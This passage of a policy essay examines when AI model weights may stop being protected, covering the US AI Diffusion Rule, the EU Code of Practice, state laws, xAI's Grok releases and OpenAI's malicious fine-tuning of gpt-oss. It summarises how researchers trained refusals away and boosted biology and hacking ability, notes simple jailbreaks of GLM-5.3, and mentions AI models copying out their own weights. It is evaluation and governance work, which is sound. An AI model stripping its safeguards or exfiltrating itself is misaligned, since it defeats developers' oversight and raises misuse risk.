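Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The bureau said it set this strict default because one leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to everything the model can do, and because weights are so easy to copy that a leak would be hard to contain.

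The security conditions came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for approved data centres abroad. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements including FedRAMP High (the strictest federal standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data), AI-specific cybersecurity, and checks on staff and suppliers. Companies had until January 2026, eight months after the licensing requirement was due to start, to meet the three paragraphs of the guidelines that applied to weights.

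The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they trained the model on advanced chips subject to US export law. Without this provision, a developer could have avoided the control by training its model in another country.

### Two exemptions for open models and weaker closed ones

Published weights needed no licence. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups could use open models to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. The bureau promised to keep watching for greater risks. Anyone could also train a published model further with up to 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly GPT-4's total training compute, without bringing the result under control.

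The other exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to spare their developers unnecessary costs. It reasoned that since everyone could get the better model, anyone planning to threaten US security "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models".

The Diffusion Rule wrote the idea of an adequate substitute into law. An exporter could decide for itself whether its model qualified, using the bureau's guidance or a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). A Chinese company could thus end US control of an American model by publishing a better open model, whereas the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets require an official to act before secrecy ends.

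### How long the rule would have controlled Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after exporters would have had to start complying. By Epoch's speculative estimate, xAI trained it with about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is five times the threshold, so the estimate could be far off and Grok 4 would still be covered. If the government had enforced the rule, xAI would have needed a licence to sell a copy of the weights to a Brazilian company, and would probably not have got one.

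The open-weight models of that summer, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would probably not have ended the export control. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes them, based on reported test results, as "knocking on the door" of the most advanced closed models, which suggests they had not quite caught up.

The end date would have depended on how the government measured the gap. Epoch found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, which would have ended the control in about October 2025. CAISI's tests placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, eight months behind the American frontier, or about level with the best models of August 2025. Grok 4 had come out a month before that, so on this measure the control would have lasted about nine months, until April 2026. Both dates are inferred from general lags, since neither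 Epoch nor CAISI was comparing open models with Grok 4 in particular.

The nine-month figure is based on the assumption that officials would have followed the bureau's explanation of the exemption, which compares how powerful the models are. The legal text instead exempts a model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train one as capable as the best published model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with only about 6 × 10^24 operations. If that is all a model of that quality needs, Grok 4 used more than 80 times the exemption's limit, and the control might never have ended, however weak Grok 4 became by comparison.

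The bureau could have avoided this result by counting the operations that a typical American developer would need, and its guidance might have said so. But the example shows that a compute threshold is a poor way to decide when protection should end, because followers often match a model with far less compute than its developer used.

The threshold was also an unreliable way to decide which models to control. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, 4E091 would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later.

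### Why the exemption suits rivals better than criminals

The exemption makes most sense as a way to protect a lead over rival states. A government that can download a better model gains little from a weaker one, so making American companies apply for licences would cost them sales without protecting anything. The bureau expected only to delay the spread of frontier AI. It set the chip allowances for approved foreign data centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. It hoped to use that time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights spread.

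A company can also keep guarding its weights as closely as before when an export control ends, as xAI could have done with Grok 4. A company that made a mistake about the exemption would have put at risk only the copies it sent abroad. But those copies could still leak, and no later rule could bring them back.

Even for rivals, the comparison is incomplete because it counts only published models, and China can also use its own companies' closed models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that observers have speculated since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that the Chinese government would eventually force its companies to keep their models closed, though the companies have continued to release open ones. If the government did so, the best open-weight model would probably improve more slowly, and the US control would last longer. Chinese companies could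 still use their own unpublished models, so the control could continue long after the American weights had stopped being useful to them.

For misuse by criminals and terrorists, published models are the right comparison, but the exemption ranks all models on a single scale, "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model could score below an open one on that scale and still be much better at something dangerous. For example, an older closed model that scored below Kimi K3 overall might still be better at attacking Chrome, where Kimi K3 trailed far behind the leading American models. The closed model's weights would then be worth stealing, even though the exemption would cover them.

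The bureau's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences and able to help people without expertise make weapons. Developers usually train such models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the control would probably never have applied. If it had, the exemption might have lifted it, because a specialised model might do badly on general benchmarks. A safer exemption would require a published model to match the closed one in each dangerous field. That would mean more testing, but the rule already assigned two government bodies to compare models.

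The exemption also treats a model that anyone can download as one that anyone can use. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes apiece. A closed model with 200 billion weights would need two. A small group might prefer the closed model, even though it is weaker, because the group could run it in private. The bureau supported its policy on open models by citing a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. According to the report's *Public Safety* section, it remains unclear how a model's size and an attacker's technical expertise change the marginal risk.

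This objection is weaker than the one about rankings. A group without its own chips can rent them or pay a hosting company to run the open model, though either might attract attention. Smaller open-weight models such as GLM-5.3-Flash are also becoming dangerous. And a group that can't afford 20 chips is unlikely to steal weights from xAI itself, so it would probably need someone else to steal and share them.

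A larger problem is that the rule would have let developers publish the weights of a dangerous model without a licence, and doing so would have removed the licence requirement for weaker closed models as well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes a tiered approach, in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the context.

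### The halt in May 2025 and US policy since

Most of the rule and most of the early complaints were about chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), chip and AI executives said the rule would stifle development, and European Union officials feared losing access to the chips they needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments.

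On 13 May 2025 the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It promised to make the change official in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and to write a replacement. Akin (2025), another law firm, reported that the announcement came with new guidance on chips for training AI models.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened US controls on chips for China, replacing the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips with case-by-case review. The bureau had argued in 2025 that countries without thousands of advanced chips could not train their own models. If more H200s reach China, its companies will probably catch up with American models sooner, and American weights will lose their strategic value sooner too.

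By the summer of 2026 the argument in Washington was about whether to restrict open-weight models themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that companies selling closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Critics of the campaign included David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and researchers and start-ups who think broad access is essential for competition and science.

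On 4 August the White House briefed the industry on its next step, a voluntary programme to test the most advanced models for security risks, which did not address the companies' concern. According to Park (2026), in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, the programme leaves out open-weight models, while closed developers face 30-day federal reviews. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the programme should include open-weight models and that Congress should make the reviews mandatory, though it acknowledges that closed models caused some of the most disturbing recent incidents.

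A review before release is most useful for an open-weight model, because it is the last chance to stop the weights from spreading. The 2025 rule at least took open-weight releases into account, since they determined which closed models needed a licence. According to Park, the 2026 programme does not examine those releases.

Because 4E091 is not enforced, American companies mostly decide for themselves how long to guard their weights. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers has an exemption similar to the US rule's, which ends protection when an open-weight model catches up.

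## The EU Code of Practice: protect until published or securely deleted

The European Union's Code of Practice is in use, unlike the US rule. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Developers who sign it promise to protect the weights of their most capable models until anyone can download them or the developer has securely deleted them. They may stop earlier if anyone can download a more capable model. The Code does not set a period in years.

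### What a developer protects, and from whom

The promise is Commitment 6 in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025). It covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access that could lead to "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The chapter names four such risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with major cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It does not include losing a lead over a rival state.

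Protection has to last for the model's whole life. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Commission guidelines on this in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The guidelines start the model's life at the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and include later development. The Code therefore covers the months before release, when the weights are worth most to a thief.

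Each developer writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outside criminals, whom the Code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This definition almost exactly matches RAND's third class of attacker. The goal must also include insiders, a term that covers disgruntled staff, planted spies, accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The Code also calls for developers to add "other expected threat actors" based on their models' current and probable future capabilities. Because it does not name states, each company decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need protection from a foreign intelligence agency.

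The required controls include a registry of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption of stored copies, limits on how fast data can leave, and a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access. A developer can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. It can also phase the controls in as a model becomes more capable, but the Code does not provide for phasing them out as a model ages.

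### What counts as the end

The Code's duty to monitor how people use a model ends when the developer retires it, but the duty to protect the weights continues. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the end point as the model being "decommissioned", which is looser than the Code's own wording. A decommissioned model can remain on a disk for years, where someone can steal it.

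The Code doesn't define secure deletion, but a company would probably need the registry to do it, since it can't delete copies it has lost track of. The Code also treats one model as having many versions, including ones without safeguards that the developer uses for testing. A company that deleted the version it sold but kept one of these could hardly claim to have deleted the model. Companies that keep their old models, as Anthropic does, may never reach this end point.

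The other end point is publication, but the text doesn't specify by whom. On a literal reading, the duty would end if a thief posted the weights online but continue if the thief kept them private.

A developer can also end the duty by publishing the weights itself, but other parts of the Code make this harder than it was under the US rule. The developer must first judge the risks acceptable, and its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it plans to distribute the model. The Code mentions fine-tuning to remove safeguards, which anyone can try once the weights are published.

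### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list.

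The Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models on the EU market, whether or not their developers have signed the Code. But the exemption for outclassed models comes from the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed would have to persuade the Commission some other way that an old model no longer needs protection. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

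Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies that have not signed the Code, so a release in Hangzhou or Beijing can end a duty that OpenAI or Anthropic took on by signing. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions. Under Commitment 6, the exemption depends only on whether the published model is more capable, not on whether it is safe.

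The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. It has not named the companies that received that set. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler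 leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI laboratories.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall can't reach stolen copies, so the useful time to enforce the rules on weights is before a theft.

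Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4.

### A retired model that is worse at everything

Suppose OpenAI has retired GPT-4 and keeps a copy. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. If Kimi K2.5 is also better at biology, hacking and every other capability that matters, GPT-4 is exempt from Commitment 6.

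The exemption would free OpenAI from every security requirement for GPT-4 in Commitment 6, including the registry and encryption. The commitment does not require OpenAI to ask permission or announce the change, though the AI Office could ask about it. Because open-weight models passed GPT-4 in 2024, before the Code existed, the Code has never required OpenAI to protect it.

The exemption covers only Commitment 6. A separate commitment requires developers to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. That commitment has no exception for outclassed models, so OpenAI would apparently have to report the theft of a model it had no duty to protect.

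These outcomes are reasonable for GPT-4, at least for misuse, but the exemption isn't limited to retired models. If it depends on a general score and open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a developer's duty to protect a new model could end within a year of release, while the company is still selling it.

### A retired model that is still better at biology

GPT-4 is an easy case because nothing suggests it kept an advantage anywhere. The table gives invented scores for a harder one.

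| Test | Open-weight model | Retired closed model |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 150 | 142 |
| Programming | 70% | 61% |
| Hacking | 55% | 48% |
| Practical biology | 30% | 45% |

Commitment 6 exempts a model if its "capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that people can download, but it doesn't specify which capabilities count. The closed model is weaker overall and in three of the four tests, but stronger in the one relevant to bioterrorism.

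An overall comparison would exempt the closed model. The best argument for this reading is that Commitment 6 omits a more demanding test that the drafters included elsewhere in the same chapter. Appendix 2 lets a developer skip some checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on either general tests or tests specific to the risk in question, and the developer must leave a margin for measurement error. Commitment 6 requires neither the risk-specific tests nor the margin.

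The argument for a stricter reading comes from the chapter's introduction, where signatories recognise the precautionary principle and accept that they should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Leaving the better biology model unguarded because it is mediocre at programming would defeat that purpose.

But this can be too strict. The chapter lists 14 kinds of capability that can be a source of systemic risk, including controlling physical systems and processing images and video. If an old model had to be worse at all 14, it might stay protected just because it was slightly better at processing video. It makes more sense to compare models on general ability and on each of the four named risks, much as Appendix 2 does.

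The Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version in comparisons under Commitment 6. A developer therefore can't qualify for the exemption by claiming that one open-weight model is better than its own at biology and a different one is better at hacking. This makes the exemption harder to get than the marginal hazard would justify, because an attacker can download both open-weight models.

A fair comparison uses a version of the developer's model without safeguards. The version the developer sells refuses dangerous questions, so testing that version would make the model look less capable than a thief would find it.

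Real models are also hard to rank. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggest that V4 Pro had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, while CAISI's tests suggest that it had not. Anthropic could therefore get either answer by choosing which tests to use, unless someone specifies them.

In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to make them apply the Code consistently. METR's template repeats the exemption without explaining which capabilities to compare. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models, so it may eventually be able to check these comparisons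 itself.

The question will probably come up more often as open-weight developers become more careful. The Code's examples of good safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of training data, one of the few safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. If an open-weight developer filtered out dangerous biology material, its release could, under an overall comparison, end the protection of closed models whose developers had not done the same.

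### Whether the exemption suits a rule against misuse

The exemption follows from the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to" capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chairs took this literally. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties concern only risks at the frontier. Under this definition, a model that falls far enough behind stops posing a systemic risk, even if it can help an amateur with a biological weapon as much as before. Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 has the opposite weakness. It refers to the resources of 2023, so no later release can satisfy it.

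Commitment 6 is better than the definition behind it in one respect, because it compares a model with those that criminals can get. A closed model therefore still needs protection if only other closed models have overtaken it.

The argument for the exemption, as for the one in the US rule, is that the hazard is already public. This argument is weakest for people who can't use the stronger free model. Besides running on cheaper hardware, a leaked model might be a testing version that never refuses, so its users wouldn't have to get past safeguards as they would with an open-weight model.

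Suppose that 40 people a year try to use the open-weight model for an attack and each has a 2% chance of success, so 0.8 attacks succeed a year on average. The old closed model would give them only a 1% chance, so none of them would switch to it if it leaked. But if the leak gave a 1% chance to five other people who otherwise had none, they would add 0.05 successful attacks a year, an increase of about 6%. Forty such people would add 0.4, an increase of 50%, but Commitment 6 treats both increases as zero.

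There are reasons to expect the smaller number. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts with simple techniques, so a model that never refuses adds little. One skilled person can also strip an open-weight model of its safeguards and share the result. And a thief who steals the old weights adds only one user unless he publishes them.

A minimum level of security, such as RAND's SL2, would deal with most of the remaining risk. A company that already protects its other systems that well could protect an outclassed model to the same level at very little extra cost. The Code could have lowered the required protection to that level once a better model is published, and dropped it entirely only after the outclassed model's own weights are published or deleted.

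### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach the security of "unreleased model weights". Developers choose the level of security themselves. The law sets no end date for this requirement and has no exemption for models that others have surpassed.

California's word "unreleased" implies that protection ends at some point, but it is unclear when. It could refer to weights that nobody outside the company has been given, or to the weights of a model that is not yet on sale. On the second reading, the framework would no longer have to cover the weights from launch day, when they are still worth stealing. The EU Code uses the same word in its list of controls, but Commitment 6 makes clear that protection continues until the weights are published or deleted.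 The first reading is more plausible for California too, since a company that sells access to a model has not released its weights.

New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to describe their protections against unauthorised access to frontier models within their control. This wording also implies that the duty ends once the weights are public or no longer exist, and the act set no end date. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

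California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company can commit itself to protecting weights for longer than the EU Code requires. Anthropic's promise to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 has no exception for when better open-weight models are available. If Anthropic put this promise in its California framework, it would have to keep protecting Claude Opus 4's weights after the Code stopped requiring it, until it revised the framework.

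## Grok and gpt-oss: two ways to decide that weights can be published

Under the EU Code, a developer can end its duty to protect a model by publishing the weights, but it judges for itself whether publication is safe. xAI and OpenAI have made that decision in different ways. xAI publishes an old Grok model some time after a newer one has replaced it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model dangerous and compared the result with models that anyone could already download.

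### xAI's timetable

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company planned to publish each model once it had completed the next one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. He contrasted this with OpenAI, which had kept GPT-4 closed.

| Model | Launched | Weights published | Age when published | xAI's newest model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months | Grok-1.5, announced the same month |
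| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months | Grok 4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently not by August 2026 | At least 18 months | Grok 4.6 |

xAI published the weights of Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5, six months later than the plan implied. Musk promised at the same time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which meant February 2026 (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). Early that month, when someone on X asked whether Grok 3 would be open, Musk answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*).

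Musk seems to have missed his date for publishing Grok 3. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, describes the model as still unpublished a year after the promise. SpaceX had meanwhile bought xAI, which became SpaceXAI (CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*). On 23 September 2026, Grok-1 was the only model among SpaceXAI's public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but this is weak evidence by itself because the company put Grok 2 on Hugging Face instead.

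Musk may have had a commercial reason to delay publishing Grok 3. He said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both had a base of 3 trillion weights. If he meant that they shared the same base model, publishing Grok 3 would have given competitors the starting point for the Grok 4 models that xAI was still selling.

xAI published Grok 2's weights a year after launching the model, so it was at least a year behind the frontier by then. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes four Chinese families, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as the leading open-weight models at that time. xAI published Grok-1's weights only four months after its launch, but the model had started well behind the frontier. GPT-4 was already a year old when Grok-1's weights came out, and no open-weight model matched it until April 2024 at the earliest.

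So neither release gave a rival state much. There is less evidence about misuse. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, gives instructions for fetching about 500 gigabytes of files and running the model on eight chips, but has no assessment of what a malicious user could do with it. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for the model, also titled *Grok 2*, lists no paper and no information about the training data.

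xAI did attach a licence to Grok 2. It allows free use for research and non-commercial projects and forbids using the model to train other large models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* explains. A licence deters companies that fear lawsuits, but criminals have no such fear. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

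### Why a successor is a poor signal

Publishing Grok 2 was probably harmless, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, which was almost certainly more capable and runs on a single chip. But xAI published the weights later than Musk had planned, and keeping to his plan would have been riskier.

xAI launched Grok 4 five months after Grok 3, so the plan called for publishing Grok 3 in July 2025. If open-weight models were then eight months behind, as CAISI later found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 3 would still have been better than anything free. The interval between a company's own models says how fast that company works, and nothing about what criminals can already get.

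GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of the danger. AISI had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within three months, and both models beat the Zero Energy network in every completed run. A company following Musk's plan would have published GPT-6 Astra around December 2026, when no free model was known to come close on that test.

A fixed wait of a year or two would avoid this in most cases, and it is easy to apply because it requires no testing. It would still fail for a model that is unusually strong in biology, because a year of progress in programming and mathematics would not produce a substitute for that model.

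### How OpenAI imitated an attacker

Developers of open models usually report how often the published version refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) criticise this evidence because an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

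They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever answers earn a reward, and rewarded answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's scores on general benchmarks held up.

Next they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text.

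The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. RAND's third class of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates, has up to $1 million for a whole operation, so by budget alone the assumed attacker is closer to a state-sponsored group. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match.

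OpenAI asked whether the retrained model reached the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, a limit on absolute hazard. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the model went significantly beyond the open-weight models already available, which is a question about marginal hazard.

### What the retrained model could do

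The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with human experts, with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the noise of all three |
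| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

For the last test, which was new, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratory work that could not be found online, and devised three faults for each. The 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so most of them scored lower.

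The one-point lead over o3 is weak evidence of better performance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested the release version rather than the paper's near-final one, reports o3 ahead on the same kind of question. Some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, so the 1.2-point gap that Zhang reports is also too small to show which model is better.

Retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The retrained model scored within three points of o3 on professional-level challenges. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Retraining had no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Most of its failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

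Wallace and colleagues also tested whether using more computing power on each task would improve the model's results. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model made no difference on the biology questions. On the hacking challenges, they estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably alert its owners.

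One result raises doubts about filtering training data, a safeguard that the EU Code recommends. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, because it may mean that attackers can't gain much by putting the missing biology back, but they say they did not try this.

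### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details of the method to METR, to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and to the researcher Daniel Kang. It also held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. In response, it added the test with unpublished protocols, added training data on finding errors in protocols, and updated an out-of-date virology test.

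OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. It did not extend to every test the practice of giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one, because partial trials suggested little gain. It kept the published-protocols test, which the reviewers thought a poor match for real laboratory problems, because dropping it would have left a gap. It also declined to add a comparison of how closed and open models refuse, because it said closed models already answered nearly all of these questions.

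SecureBio also ran its own tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. According to the model card, SecureBio's broader judgement was that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and had less depth.

The reviewers commented on the method, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that gpt-oss fell short of High in biology and hacking. OpenAI also did the comparison with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking itself, because those models came out after SecureBio had finished. That comparison supported the claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. Outsiders can now repeat most of it, since all the models in it except OpenAI's closed ones are free to download, but OpenAI kept the retrained versions of gpt-oss private.

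### Where the marginal-risk argument comes from

Zhang traces the term "marginal risk" to Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 about the effects of open models on society. They ask an analyst to name a specific threat, work out how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models, and then estimate how much risk an open model adds. Much of the alarm about open models arose without the second step. For example, a chatbot's answer about a pathogen can look frightening, but it adds little risk if a search engine gives the same answer.

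Kapoor and colleagues also list the distinctive properties of open weights, including easier customisation, local use and the developer's loss of control. They want evidence of how much risk open weights add, and don't think the loss of control settles whether to publish, because the same properties produce both the benefits and the dangers.

The 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this reasoning to US policy. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to restrict them if evidence of danger appeared, but not restrict them yet. Zhang counts the NTIA among the government bodies that recognise holding back weights as one of the strongest safeguards, and complains that none of them has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

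### Small steps and a moving baseline

OpenAI's researchers themselves raise the objection that a series of releases could carry open models to High or beyond without any clear jump, a "boiling frog" dynamic. This might take only a few releases. On the hands-on knowledge test, a strong individual expert scores 63%, and a panel's most common answers score 80%. If an open model scored 64% and each new release added four points, about the lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek in SecureBio's tests, the fourth new release would match the panel.

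A limit on absolute hazard solves this problem if developers keep to it. gpt-oss had to stay below the High threshold no matter what competitors had published, while a developer using only the relative test would have no such limit.

The baseline also changed during OpenAI's evaluation. At first the main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss looked better than it in biology. Then Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot published Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that no open model was consistently ahead. These releases strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss within a few weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

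Critics argue that comparing new models with those already published lets the accepted level of risk rise from one release to the next. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. It gives the example of Meta, which published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone who uses its models as a comparison, and gpt-oss in turn becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

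OpenAI could answer that people would still have had copies of Kimi K2 if it had withheld gpt-oss. That is right for a single decision, but the next developer can use the same excuse to publish its own weights.

The answer is also weaker for publishing than for storage. A developer that relaxes its security after a better open model appears still keeps its weights private, so harm requires a theft. Publishing makes the model available to everyone at once, and one model may be easier to use than another with the same scores. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs a rack of chips, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out how easily people can run or retrain a model, an omission that favoured release.

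Other choices biased the comparison against release. The researchers retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous but left the other open models as they were, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with Kimi K2. The two biases don't simply cancel out, because one concerns how capable the models are and the other concerns how many people can use them.

### When the test result expires

A test in 2025 can only use the methods available then, but better tools and cheaper hardware can later make the same weights more dangerous, as with Claude Opus 4. A developer that has published its weights can no longer react when this happens. The researchers list limitations that a later attacker might overcome with larger and more varied training sets, more elaborate software around the model, and specialist hacking tools.

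The margin below High may also have been small. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, but by July 2025 it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss adds little to what is already public could hold for years, because new tools that improve gpt-oss will usually improve Kimi K2 as well. Its finding that gpt-oss falls short of High is probably less durable, because better tools could bring every open model of 2025 up to that threshold. Anyone relying on an absolute threshold therefore needs a margin wide enough for years of progress, and OpenAI does not say how wide its margin was. The researchers expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and they think safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model for particular tasks.

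### The case for publishing retired models

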